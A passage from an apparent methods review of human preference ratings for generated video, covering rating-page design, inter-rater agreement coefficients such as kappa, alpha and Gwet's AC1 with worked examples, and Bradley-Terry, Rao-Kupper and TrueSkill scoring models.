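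Toloka checks video playback instead of elapsed time. Its ready-made template for comparing videos checks only that the videos have been played, but a researcher can require workers to watch them to the end. The required viewing time then depends on the length of each video, whereas a ten-second timer does almost nothing for a ten-minute video.

The organisers of the Minecraft contest could have used a check like this to learn whether raters were skipping ahead. But making everyone watch to the end would have cost more, and some matches are obvious long before then. If one player has built a house and the other is still lost in the forest with a minute left, the last minute is unlikely to change the vote.

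Neither kind of lock proves that a rater watched the videos, because a rater can start them, read something in another window and come back to guess. But both remove most of the incentive to rush, since a careless answer takes nearly as long as a careful one.

The lock also makes inattentive raters harder to spot. A rater who votes after one second on pair after pair stands out when there is no lock, but with a lock those votes arrive just after the buttons unlock, along with the votes of attentive raters who had already decided. Response times could still help, for example if someone always votes within a fraction of a second of the unlocking. But *WorldJen* removed the times from its released data, so outside researchers can't look for this pattern.

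Pages also differ in whether raters can change an answer. *WorldJen* saves the vote as soon as the rater clicks, then loads the next pair, so an accidental click probably stays in the data. It never shows the same person a pair twice, so the co-author who judged every pair twice to test consistency had to use a second account. Shao and colleagues asked experts for three separate judgements on each pair and let them change any of the three before submitting. Experts could therefore correct slips, but they could also adjust the first answer after thinking about the third.

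### Instructions on the page and the answers on offer

Raters often need to know what a video was supposed to show. *WorldJen* tells them to judge how faithfully each video follows the prompt. The page shows a short summary of the prompt, and the full text appears when the rater moves the mouse over it. This keeps the page tidy, but a rater who reads only the summary may miss a requirement. Zhou and colleagues put the required lines of speech on the page so that raters would check them word for word. Shao and colleagues showed the user's original request, the intended length and any reference images or videos above the pair.

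The page also determines how raters can respond when a decision is close or impossible. *WorldJen* offers no tie or skip option and instructs raters to choose "slightly better", the weakest of the three strengths, even when they see no difference. Its ranking of generators ignores the strength and counts only which clip won.

The strength ratings would be hard to use anyway, because raters interpret them so differently. One rater chose "much better" for 5 percent of pairs and another for 63 percent. The two did not judge exactly the same pairs, but a gap that large probably reflects different ideas of what "much" means.

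Shao and colleagues let raters choose a winner, "both good" or "both bad", instead of offering a single tie option. Zhou and colleagues offered "Tie" when raters compared speech or overall faithfulness to the prompt, but did not use comparisons for written text in the videos. A comparison would end in a tie whether both generators filled a shop sign with gibberish or both spelled it perfectly, so raters scored the text in each video separately as good, OK or poor.

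*TasteRoute* goes further in separating the reasons for not choosing, by offering "no preference" and "cannot judge" as different answers. Its nine annotators began with a six-step introduction to the task. They answered five questions about their taste in videos, then one that checked whether they understood that they should choose the video they would personally rather receive. A banner reminded them that there was no right choice. They then compared four pairs of videos.

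Anyone who chose "cannot judge" had to give one of four reasons: a playback problem, an unclear prompt, two unacceptable videos, or a difference that wasn't meaningful. The first two are obstacles to judging, and recording them lets researchers repair a broken file or rewrite a confusing prompt. The other two are closer to judgements. Someone who finds both videos unacceptable has already assessed them, and "the difference is not meaningful" is hard to distinguish from "no preference", so two annotators with the same reaction could easily choose different options.

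Annotators had these options only in the four opening comparisons, which *TasteRoute* used to build a first profile of each person's taste. In the main task, they rated each video for faults and overall acceptability, then dragged up to six videos into order, placing any ties together. Because the two steps are separate, an annotator can rank one bad video above another without suggesting that either is good enough to use.

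### What published studies leave out

Most studies describe much less than this. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016, taken from major conferences and journals, plus papers on other well-known models. Of these, 44 relied entirely on automatic metrics. Of the 45 that used human raters, nearly 70 percent asked for comparisons and 17 used three- or five-point scales. These add up to more than 45, so a few papers presumably used both.

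Only nine papers gave details of the interface, and none shared its code. Two checked answer quality using inter-rater agreement. Many left out how many raters there were, where they came from or what they were paid, and many had raters judge fewer than 100 videos from each generator. The survey is from 2024, so it doesn't show how common these gaps are now. The newer designs described above can't show that either, since they can be discussed only because their papers have detailed appendices.

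A paper might report only that raters preferred generator A to generator B in 60 percent of comparisons. If A was always on the left, the generators could be equally good. For example, if a fifth of the votes came from people who clicked left without looking, and the rest split evenly, A would get 20 percent of all votes from the careless raters and 40 percent from the careful ones. Readers could rule this out if the paper reported that the sides were random.

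How researchers treat ties can change the meaning of the result just as much. If half of all answers were ties and the researchers dropped them, a reported 60 percent preference for A means that raters chose A in only 30 percent of all comparisons and B in 20 percent. A developer deciding whether to pay more for A would probably want to know how many answers were ties.

Other missing details limit what the result applies to. Without the display size, a reader can't tell whether raters could have seen fine detail. The reader also needs the playback rules to know whether raters watched each video once or several times, or had to watch it at all. Someone who repeats the study with different settings and gets 52 percent won't know whether the difference comes from the raters, the page or chance.

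A screenshot of the rating interface shows the layout and the wording of the buttons, but usually not whether the clips looped, what happened when one failed to load, or when the buttons unlocked. The code would show all of this, and Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing theirs.

The votes are also worth publishing, ideally with the side chosen and the time of each vote. Public leaderboards can collect votes on many more generators than a single research team could, but they may not share them. *TasteRoute* notes that one such leaderboard, Artificial Analysis's Video Arena, does not release its data. Outside researchers therefore can't check its votes for a bias toward the left-hand video or for people who voted before the videos could have finished.

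## How agreement between raters is measured

The same votes can produce very different agreement figures. Two raters may give the same answer on four pairs out of five and still have an agreement coefficient below zero. Recording those votes by screen position instead of by system can raise the coefficient to 0.60. To interpret a figure, readers need to know which formula the researchers used and how they recorded the votes.

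Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs of clips. Each pair has one clip from system X and one from system Y, and they cannot call a tie. Both choose X's clip in 80 pairs. In 10 pairs Ana chooses Y's clip and Ben chooses X's, and in another 10 they do the reverse. They never both choose Y's clip.

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of clip pairs on which raters give the same answer. If two raters match on 80 of 100 clip pairs, their agreement is 0.80. With more than two raters, researchers count matches between every two raters. If three people judge a clip pair and split two to one, only one of the three possible matches occurs, so that clip pair scores one third. This is the lowest possible score for three raters, because at least two of them must choose the same clip.

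Percent agreement is easy to understand, and every study should report it. But raters sometimes agree by chance, and they do so more often when one answer is common. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a page on medical statistics, describes a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of observers agreed on 60 to 82.5 percent of the cases. Two observers who each answered "appropriate" at random 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 for both answering "appropriate", plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both answering "not appropriate").

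### Kappa and alpha

Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse. Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that the common coefficients use the same observed agreement but estimate chance agreement differently.

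Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort items into unordered categories, according to *Beyond kappa*, a review by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999). To estimate chance agreement, researchers multiply the two raters' proportions for each answer and add the products. Ana and Ben each chose X for 90 of 100 pairs and Y for the other 10, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. They agreed on 80 pairs, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

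Cohen's kappa suits a study of two particular raters because it calculates chance agreement from how often each of them chose each side. Oddly, this means that opposite habits can raise kappa. Suppose two raters agree on 60 percent of pairs, but one chooses the left clip 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. Chance agreement is then 0.42 and kappa is 0.31. If each had chosen the left clip half the time, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 60 percent would give a kappa of 0.20.

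Fleiss' kappa avoids this by pooling all raters' answers before estimating chance agreement. Every pair of clips needs the same number of raters, but they can be different people each time, which suits a crowd. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all pairs of clips. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared frequencies of each answer in the pool. Gwet points out that, despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Ana chose each answer as often as Ben did, so the result is again −0.11.

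Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. Ana and Ben gave 200 answers, 180 for X and 20 for Y. Two answers drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Ana and Ben disagreed on 0.20 of the pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.181, which is also about −0.11. With this much data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same.

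Alpha is more useful when raters have judged different numbers of pairs. For a pair of clips with m answers, the calculation compares each answer with every other and divides by m − 1, so a pair with four answers has a weight of four, rather than twelve for the ordered comparisons among them. The calculation excludes pairs with only one answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible answers are missing and another is the only answer to its item, so the calculation uses 40 answers.

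In many crowd datasets, not every annotator judges every pair. In *WorldJen*, for example, four of the seven annotators judged 150 or fewer of the 750 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha can use all their answers except those on pairs that only one annotator judged.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet designed AC1 for data in which one answer dominates. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people by whether they have a trait. The raters agree on 94.4 percent of the people, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd, and argues that pi and kappa treat every answer as a possible guess, although raters probably guess only some of the time.

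According to Gwet, two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Raters who always guessed between two answers would choose each about half the time, so a lopsided split suggests that raters rarely guess. AC1 therefore estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled frequency of one answer. With more than two possible answers, the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p) over all answers, divided by one less than the number of answers.

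For Ana and Ben, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.76. Because 90 percent of the answers were X, kappa's formula gives a high chance agreement, while AC1's gives a low one, on the assumption that such a lopsided split is evidence that the raters knew what they were doing.

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated raters in a population where 95 percent of people had the trait. Kappa was 32 to 60 percent too low on average, while AC1 was off by about 2 percent at most. Xie (2013) also recommends AC1 over kappa. But Gwet's simulated raters either guessed evenly between the two answers or gave the correct one, much as AC1 assumes. Real raters may favour one answer when they guess, and questions of taste may have no correct answer.

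### The same votes by position

Now suppose the researchers record the votes as "left" and "right". Ana and Ben saw the same layout for each pair, and X was on the left half the time, both when they agreed and when they disagreed. There are then 40 pairs where both chose left, 40 where both chose right, and 10 disagreements each way. Each rater chose left 50 times and right 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

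| Measure | Answers recorded as X or Y | Answers recorded as left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The coefficients match in the last column because the two answers are equally common there. Each coefficient then equals 2p − 1, where p is the percent agreement expressed as a proportion, apart from a tiny adjustment in alpha.

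Kappa changes so much because recording by system includes the raters' shared preference for X in the chance agreement. Kappa then measures only whether they agree about the exceptions, the prompts on which Y did better. These raters disagreed about all of them, since each found ten exceptions and they had none in common, whereas two people picking ten pairs each at random would share one on average. When choices are recorded by position, kappa measures whether the raters choose the same clip more often than two people tossing coins would.

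The negative kappa is a useful warning for a program like the one in *TasteRoute*, which picks the best generator for each request and so has to learn the exceptions. The 0.60 is usually more relevant for a reward model, which learns from which clip won.

Blinding and random placement are another reason to prefer the 0.60. Under these conditions, careless raters choose X only about half the time, so the 90 percent preference for X must come from the clips. This makes 0.50 a better estimate than 0.82 of how often careless raters would agree.

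Recording answers by position can reveal that raters favour one side without watching the clips, which AC1 would hide. Suppose two raters each press "left" 90 percent of the time without watching. They agree on about 82 percent of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 is high because it assumes that guessers choose both answers equally often, whereas these two mostly choose "left".

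A study should therefore report percent agreement, the name of the coefficient, the categories, how often raters chose each one, and how many people judged each pair. With two raters and two possible answers, readers can compute every coefficient in the table from the counts of the four answer combinations.

If the page shuffles the left and right clips separately for each rater, two raters who prefer the same clip may press different keys. Comparing their key presses directly would count this as a disagreement. Before measuring agreement, researchers should randomly choose one fixed order for each pair and convert every rater's answers to it.

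### Ties, missing answers and degrees of preference

Suppose the page had offered a tie button, and Ana had pressed it on the 20 pairs where she and Ben disagreed, while Ben never used it. With answers recorded by position, Ana would now have 40 lefts, 40 rights and 20 ties. Chance agreement would fall to 0.40 and kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.67, even though she and Ben would still match on the same 80 pairs.

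If the researchers discard every pair with a tie, Ana and Ben agree on all 80 remaining pairs and kappa becomes 1.00. If they give half credit when one rater says "tie" and the other picks a side, percent agreement becomes 0.90. A paper could report any of these figures as the agreement between Ana and Ben.

Treating "can't tell" as a missing answer causes the same problem. If Ana had pressed it on the 20 pairs, Ben's answers to those pairs would have had no partner, so alpha would have excluded them and again been 1.00. Alpha handles missing answers well when they are missing for reasons unrelated to the clips, such as a worker going home, but it can't correct for raters skipping the hard pairs. A study that removes "can't tell" answers should at least report how common they were.

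Selecting pairs before measuring agreement can also raise it. *VQ-Jarvis* first had three AI models judge 30,000 pairs of restored videos, then removed those on which the models were inconsistent, leaving about 18,000. People would probably agree more often on the remaining pairs than on the original set.

When raters also say how much better the winner is, an ordinary kappa counts "much better" against "slightly better" as a complete disagreement, even if both raters chose the same clip. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced weights that make small disagreements count less than large ones. Alpha can do the same by weighting each disagreement by the distance between the two answers.

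For ordered grades, Krippendorff weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. The distance is the number of answers in the grades between them, plus half of the answers in the two grades themselves. If there are five grades from "left much better" through "tie" to "right much better", and each is used 20 times, neighbouring grades are 20 answers apart and the two ends are 80 apart. The weights are therefore 400 and 6,400, so a complete reversal counts 16 times as much as a one-grade difference. In Krippendorff's example with the missing answers, alpha is 0.743 if the answers are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements are between neighbours.

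An ordinal distance is suitable when strength of preference matters and the scale has a natural order, but less so for a ranking that counts only wins. On *WorldJen*'s six-grade scale, which has no tie, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours. If raters use the grades equally often, swapping the winner between these two grades counts as no larger a disagreement than moving from "slightly" to "clearly". "Can't tell" has no place on an ordered scale, and "both good" and "both bad" would both have to go in the middle, although they mean opposite things.

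### Circular choices

A rater who prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a circular triad. No ranking of the three clips fits those choices. Raters may do this through carelessness or because the clips are almost equal, but a careful rater can also do it by judging each pair on a different, reasonable standard. For example, A may be sharper than B, B may move more smoothly than C, and C may follow the prompt better than A.

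Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a way of counting these circles in 1940. One rater compares every possible pair from a set of n clips. For each clip, researchers take the number of wins, w, and calculate w(w − 1)/2. They subtract the sum of these from the number of possible triads, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which gives the number of circular triads, d. The coefficient of consistence is then:

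- 1 − 24d / (n³ − n), if n is odd
- 1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n), if n is even

If Ana compares five clips in all ten possible pairs, she might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while preferring each of these three to D and E, and D to E. The clips then have 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins. Adding up w(w − 1)/2 for each clip, where w is its number of wins, gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9. Subtracting this from the ten possible triads leaves one circular triad. Five clips can produce at most five circular triads, so the coefficient of consistence is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

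A coefficient of 1 means that the choices fit a perfect ranking, and 0 means that they contain as many circular triads as possible. When someone guesses, a quarter of the triads are circular on average. With five clips, that is 2.5 of the ten triads, which gives an average coefficient of 0.50 rather than 0.

Iida, who adapted the method to another kind of comparison data, notes that the original test does not allow for ties, which cause difficulties. The design also has to include complete sets of pairs. Systems that train a reward model usually show new segments each time, so there may be no triads to check. *WorldJen*, however, compared every pair of the six videos for each prompt, so each annotator who judged all 750 pairs produced 50 complete sets, and anyone with the published votes could count the circular triads in them.

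A group's majority preferences can also be circular even when no individual rater's preferences are. If one rater ranks three clips A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The annotators for *TasteRoute* ranked videos, so their individual preferences could not be circular, but their majority preferences were circular for 7 percent of the requests.

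### Kendall's coefficient of agreement

Kendall's coefficient of agreement, u, measures how closely several raters' choices match across a set of clips. The calculation, described in Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*, starts from a table showing how many raters preferred each clip to each of the others. Researchers count the matching answers between every pair of raters, divide by the number of possible matches, double the result and subtract one.

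For example, four raters compare three clips two at a time, and their votes on the three comparisons split 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. Four raters form six rater pairs, and six, three and two of these agree on the respective comparisons, for a total of 11 agreements out of 18. That is 61 percent agreement, and u is 2 × 11/18 − 1 = 0.22.

The coefficient is thus percent agreement rescaled, with chance agreement fixed at one half. For Ana and Ben's 80 percent agreement, it is 0.60, the same value as when answers are recorded by position. Its maximum is 1, but its minimum depends on the number of raters, according to R Documentation's *kendall.u*. The minimum is −1 for two raters but only −1/3 for three or four, because when there are only two possible answers, at least two of any three raters must agree.

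The standard calculation of u requires each rater to judge every pair exactly once, which is realistic for a few volunteers and a dozen clips but rarely for a crowd. *The measurement of consensus in pair-comparison studies* (Campos, 1969) argued that u is not an appropriate measure of consensus and proposed another index.

### Reliable averages from unreliable votes

Video-quality researchers often use split-half reliability to check whether another group of people would have produced the same average scores. They split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's scores for every video, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages.

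Madhusudana, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos*, asked 85 students to rate videos one at a time in a laboratory. Each of the 480 videos received at least 42 ratings. They split the ratings randomly into halves 100 times, and the median correlation between the two halves was 0.96. The median correlation between one person's scores and the overall averages was lower, at 0.75.

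Both figures can be true because averaging partly cancels out individual errors. If raters are interchangeable and any two have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With about 21 ratings in each half, a correlation of 0.96 implies a correlation of only about 0.53 between two individual students. The formula also predicts a correlation of about 0.73 between one student and the average, close to the 0.75 that the researchers found.

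A majority vote can be reliable even when individual raters often disagree. Suppose one clip in each pair really is better, and each rater picks it 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on only 58 percent of pairs (both are right on 49 percent and both are wrong on 9 percent). If the better clip appears on each side equally often, kappa is 0.16. But the majority vote of 25 such raters picks the better clip about 98 percent of the time. Models that estimate a latent score for each clip or system also rely on raters' errors cancelling out.

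A high split-half correlation also depends on how much the videos differ. The students' videos ranged from uncompressed to the heaviest compression and from 24 to 120 frames per second. Almost anyone can tell such extremes apart, which raises the correlation. The same raters would probably have produced a lower correlation on videos of nearly equal quality. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a mistake that all the raters make.

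To apply the method to paired clips, researchers can calculate each clip's share of wins in each half. They should divide the raters rather than the votes, because otherwise the same person's habits can appear in both halves and make the result look more repeatable than it is.

*WorldJen* defends its modest agreement between annotators by arguing that its ranking of generators is stable. Each generator appears in about 900 votes, so clear differences can emerge even if people often disagree about a particular pair. But the published uncertainty ranges come from resampling individual votes, and three people cast more than four fifths of those votes. The ranges therefore show how much the ranking might change with other votes from much the same people, and a different group of annotators could change it more.

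### Figures from recent video studies

Few recent papers on paired videos report enough detail to compare their agreement figures. The table lists two that do, and a third study in which people compared text labels for the same video frame. In that study, *SERUM*, Phu, de Langis et al. (2026) asked five colleagues whether an early or a late version of an AI model's label better described what was happening.

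| Study | Task | Raters | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldJen* | Choose the better of two generated videos, no ties | 7 | Mean percent agreement | 66.9% |
| | | | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.273 |
| *TasteRoute* | Rank up to six generated videos; comparisons with a tie excluded | 9 | Percent agreement, at least one video rejected | 83–85% |
| | | | Percent agreement, both acceptable but one with a defect | 64–66% |
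| | | | Percent agreement, both without defects | 57–62% |
| Phu and colleagues | Choose the better of two text labels for a video frame | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 |

*WorldJen* reports 66.9 percent agreement and an alpha of 0.273. If the answers had been evenly split, that level of agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.34. One answer may have been more common than the other, for instance if the researchers listed the generators in a fixed order. A split of about 65 to 35 would account for the gap. Alternatively, the mean may weight each pair of annotators differently than alpha does.

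In Phu and colleagues' study, the five raters preferred the late label in 76 to 83 percent of cases. If Phu and colleagues recorded the answers as "early" and "late", an alpha of 0.41 implies that two raters agreed about 80 percent of the time, the same as Ana and Ben. The five raters' coefficient is much higher because they sometimes gave the less common answer in the same cases, which Ana and Ben never did.

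*TasteRoute*'s figures come from 19,338 cases in which two annotators compared the same two videos and each preferred one. That number overstates the independent evidence, because a single ranking of six videos produces 15 comparisons, but the differences between the rows are still large. Agreement could be around 80 percent in a dataset with many broken videos and around 60 percent in one with only good videos, even with the same annotators. Agreement may therefore fall as generators improve, even if the annotators get no worse.

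"Agreement" can also mean how often a model's choices match people's. *VQ-Jarvis* reports this kind of agreement as 56 percent for an existing quality model, 78 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 93 percent for its own judge. These figures don't show how often the people agreed with each other.

### What counts as good agreement

Many papers interpret coefficients using verbal labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. In the top two bands, according to an encyclopedia article on *Fleiss's kappa*, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 is "almost perfect". *WorldJen* describes its coefficient of 0.273 as "fair", the label for 0.21 to 0.40.

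These labels are a poor standard for deciding whether agreement is acceptable, because the same votes can get different labels under different formulas. Ana and Ben's agreement is "poor" with kappa by system, "moderate" with kappa by position, and "substantial" with AC1. A researcher could get a better label just by switching formulas.

Sampling error can also move a result across a boundary. For two answers and chance agreement fixed at one half, Gwet's formula for the variance is 4a(1 − a)/n, where a is percent agreement and n is the number of pairs. With Ana and Ben's 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.08, so a 95 percent interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of clips, because the calculation treats the raters as fixed, and the result might differ by much more with two other raters.

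Older published intervals for kappa may also be wrong. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) found mistakes in the formulas then in use. These mistakes apparently made kappa look less precise than it was.

A significance test shows only that agreement is probably better than chance, not that it is good enough. With thousands of votes, even a kappa of 0.05 can be statistically significant.

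Researchers can better judge agreement by considering what the labels are for. Agreement of 67 percent is worrying if one person's vote will decide whether a clip is safe to publish, but it may be enough to rank six generators with hundreds of votes each. If the labels will train a reward model, researchers can check whether the model predicts new votes about as well as one rater's votes predict another's.

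Researchers who find low agreement often attribute it to close pairs or differences in taste. *WorldJen* attributes its overall agreement of 66.9 percent to the subjectivity of video preferences. That is plausible, but inattention could also produce that figure. Calculating agreement separately for each pair of generators would help distinguish the two. If annotators nearly always agreed when the best generator was compared with the worst, and disagreed mainly on generators of similar quality, inattention would be a less likely explanation.

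In *TasteRoute*, the same nine people agreed on 83 to 85 percent of comparisons when someone had rejected one of the videos, so they can't have been guessing throughout. Their agreement fell as the videos improved, which is consistent with close pairs or differences in taste. The subject mattered less, except that agreement on pairs without defects was 18 percentage points higher for cartoon and 3D prompts.

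This still doesn't show whether raters disagree because the two clips are close or because their tastes differ. Showing raters the same pair more than once can help. If a rater is consistent but often disagrees with the others, taste is the more likely reason.

What researchers should do with split votes depends on whether the clips are close in quality or the raters have different tastes. When a pair is close, either label does little harm, and more raters can reveal a small difference if there is one. If nine people split five to four because five like a stylised look and four like realism, the majority label is wrong for four of them, and recruiting 900 more people would only measure the split more precisely. In *TasteRoute*, the other annotators' favourite video was also the annotator's own favourite only 34 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 28 percent for a random pick.

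## From votes to scores: models of choices and raters

Researchers usually collect votes to rank generators or to assign a reward to behaviour that nobody has judged. To do either with votes that partly contradict one another, they assume a model of how raters choose and then find the scores that make the collected votes most likely.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model gives each clip or system a positive number called its strength. The odds that a rater prefers A to B are the ratio of their strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, raters choose A 75 percent of the time:

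P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Bradley and Terry suggested this formula in 1952, although Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it back to at least 1929. Researchers often write each strength as the exponential of a score, which can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

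The predicted chance that a rater chooses the higher-scoring clip depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and 2.2 gives 90 percent. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these predictions, so researchers have to fix the zero point, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

The model also predicts preferences between clips that nobody has compared. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 4 to 1. A simple win rate can't provide such predictions, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, it also penalises a generator that is mostly compared with strong opponents. But the model cannot represent circular preferences. It gives all three clips in a circular triad about the same score, as it would if raters had chosen at random.

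At the best-fitting strengths, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A system that has never lost has no best-fitting strength, because raising its strength always makes the votes more likely. Hunter explains that the same problem arises when a group of systems wins every comparison with the rest. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, avoid this problem by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

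### Adding up rewards over a clip

A ranking of six generators needs only six scores, but a reward model has to score clips it has never seen. Christiano and colleagues therefore calculate a clip's score by adding up the predicted rewards for all its steps:

P(left beats right) = exp(sum of left rewards) / (exp(sum of left rewards) + exp(sum of right rewards))

If the rewards in the left Hopper clip add up to 3.2 and those in the right clip add up to 1.0, the model predicts a 90 percent chance that a rater chooses left. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual answer. The penalty is 0.11 if the rater chose left and 2.30 if the rater chose right, so an answer the model gave a low probability changes the rewards much more. If the rater judges the clips a tie, training moves the two totals closer together.

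Summing rewards implies that raters don't care when something happens in a clip and that small advantages accumulate. If one robot earns 0.1 more than the other at every step, the model predicts that raters will choose it 82 percent of the time after 15 steps and 99.8 percent after 60. That is realistic only if raters notice small advantages and add them up. Regret-based models, which a later section covers, drop the assumption that people judge by summed reward.

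### Wrong answers on easy pairs

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the adjusted probability is:

0.9 × (modelled preference) + 0.05

A modelled preference of 0.90 becomes 0.86. Even if one clip is overwhelmingly better, the result can't exceed 0.95, because raters who answer at random pick the worse clip half the time.

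Without the adjustment, the model predicts almost no errors on easy pairs. If two clips' scores differ by 8, it puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 3,000. People who answer every few seconds press the wrong key or look away more often than that, and they can do so even when the answer is obvious. A constant error rate accounts for these slips, while the Bradley-Terry part of the model still accounts for raters' uncertainty about close pairs.

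The adjustment also limits the effect of a rater's slip. If a rater presses the wrong key on the pair with a difference of 8, the plain model incurs a penalty of 8, which training can reduce only by moving the scores of two very different clips closer together. With the adjustment, the penalty never exceeds 3.0. But a reward model that is confidently wrong also learns little from a rater's correction, because the adjustment treats it as a likely slip.

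The adjustment assumes that every contractor answers at random ten percent of the time, and that these random answers split evenly between left and right. Hunter describes a version of Bradley-Terry for sports that multiplies the home team's strength by a constant. Researchers could treat the left side of the screen as "home" and estimate how much it helps a clip, if they recorded which clip appeared there.

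### Ties and uncertain scores

Christiano and colleagues' formula has no separate probability for a tie. Rao and Kupper added one in 1967, and Zhang and colleagues use their model to rank video generators. It has one extra number, θ, which is greater than 1:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(θa + b))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. With θ = 2 and equal strengths, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If A is four times as strong as B, A wins 67 percent of the time, B wins 11 percent of the time and they tie 22 percent of the time. As θ approaches 1, ties disappear and the model becomes Bradley-Terry.

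In Hunter's explanation of θ, a judge estimates the difference between the two scores, with some error, and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold, log θ. A tie is therefore evidence that the two systems are close. The model uses one threshold for everybody, although some raters call ties freely and others almost never do. It also doesn't account for "can't tell" answers, which may be unrelated to how close the systems are.

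TrueSkill, which the Minecraft organisers used for their ranking, keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed it for online games (*TrueSkill*). The model assumes that a player performs somewhat above or below their true skill in each match, and that the better performance wins unless the gap is small enough for a draw. The system updates both players after every match, and a surprising result changes the estimates more than an expected one.

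On Microsoft's Xbox Live service, new players start with a skill estimate of 25 and an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 8.33. The displayed score is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so they start at zero. A player with an estimate of 32 and an uncertainty of 4 has a displayed score of 20, and ranks below a player with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2, who has a score of 24. Herbrich and colleagues note that close matches are the most enjoyable and informative, since nobody can predict the result.

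The rules of a video game decide who won, so TrueSkill doesn't need to model a judge. When people vote on clips, TrueSkill treats each vote as a match result, so a rater's odd habits affect the scores. Its uncertainty about a clip's score shrinks as votes accumulate, even if most of them come from the same person.

### How much extra raters help

Suppose each rater picks the better clip 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on 68 percent of pairs (both right on 64 percent, both wrong on 4 percent). A majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time (all three right on 51.2 percent of pairs, exactly two right on 38.4 percent), and a majority of five about 94 percent. Going from one rater to three therefore raises accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, but adding two more raises it by less than 5.

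Combining raters' votes improves accuracy less when the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a trick that fools everyone, such as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object. Each rater can still be right 80 percent of the time overall by getting 89 percent of the other pairs right. A majority of three is then right on 87 percent of all pairs and a majority of five on 89 percent, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 90 percent. Two raters agree on 82 percent of pairs, compared with 68 percent if their mistakes were independent, so researchers who looked only at agreement would conclude that the labels had improved.

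Adding raters can even make the majority vote less accurate. On pairs where each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority vote is right 35 percent of the time with three raters and 32 percent with five.

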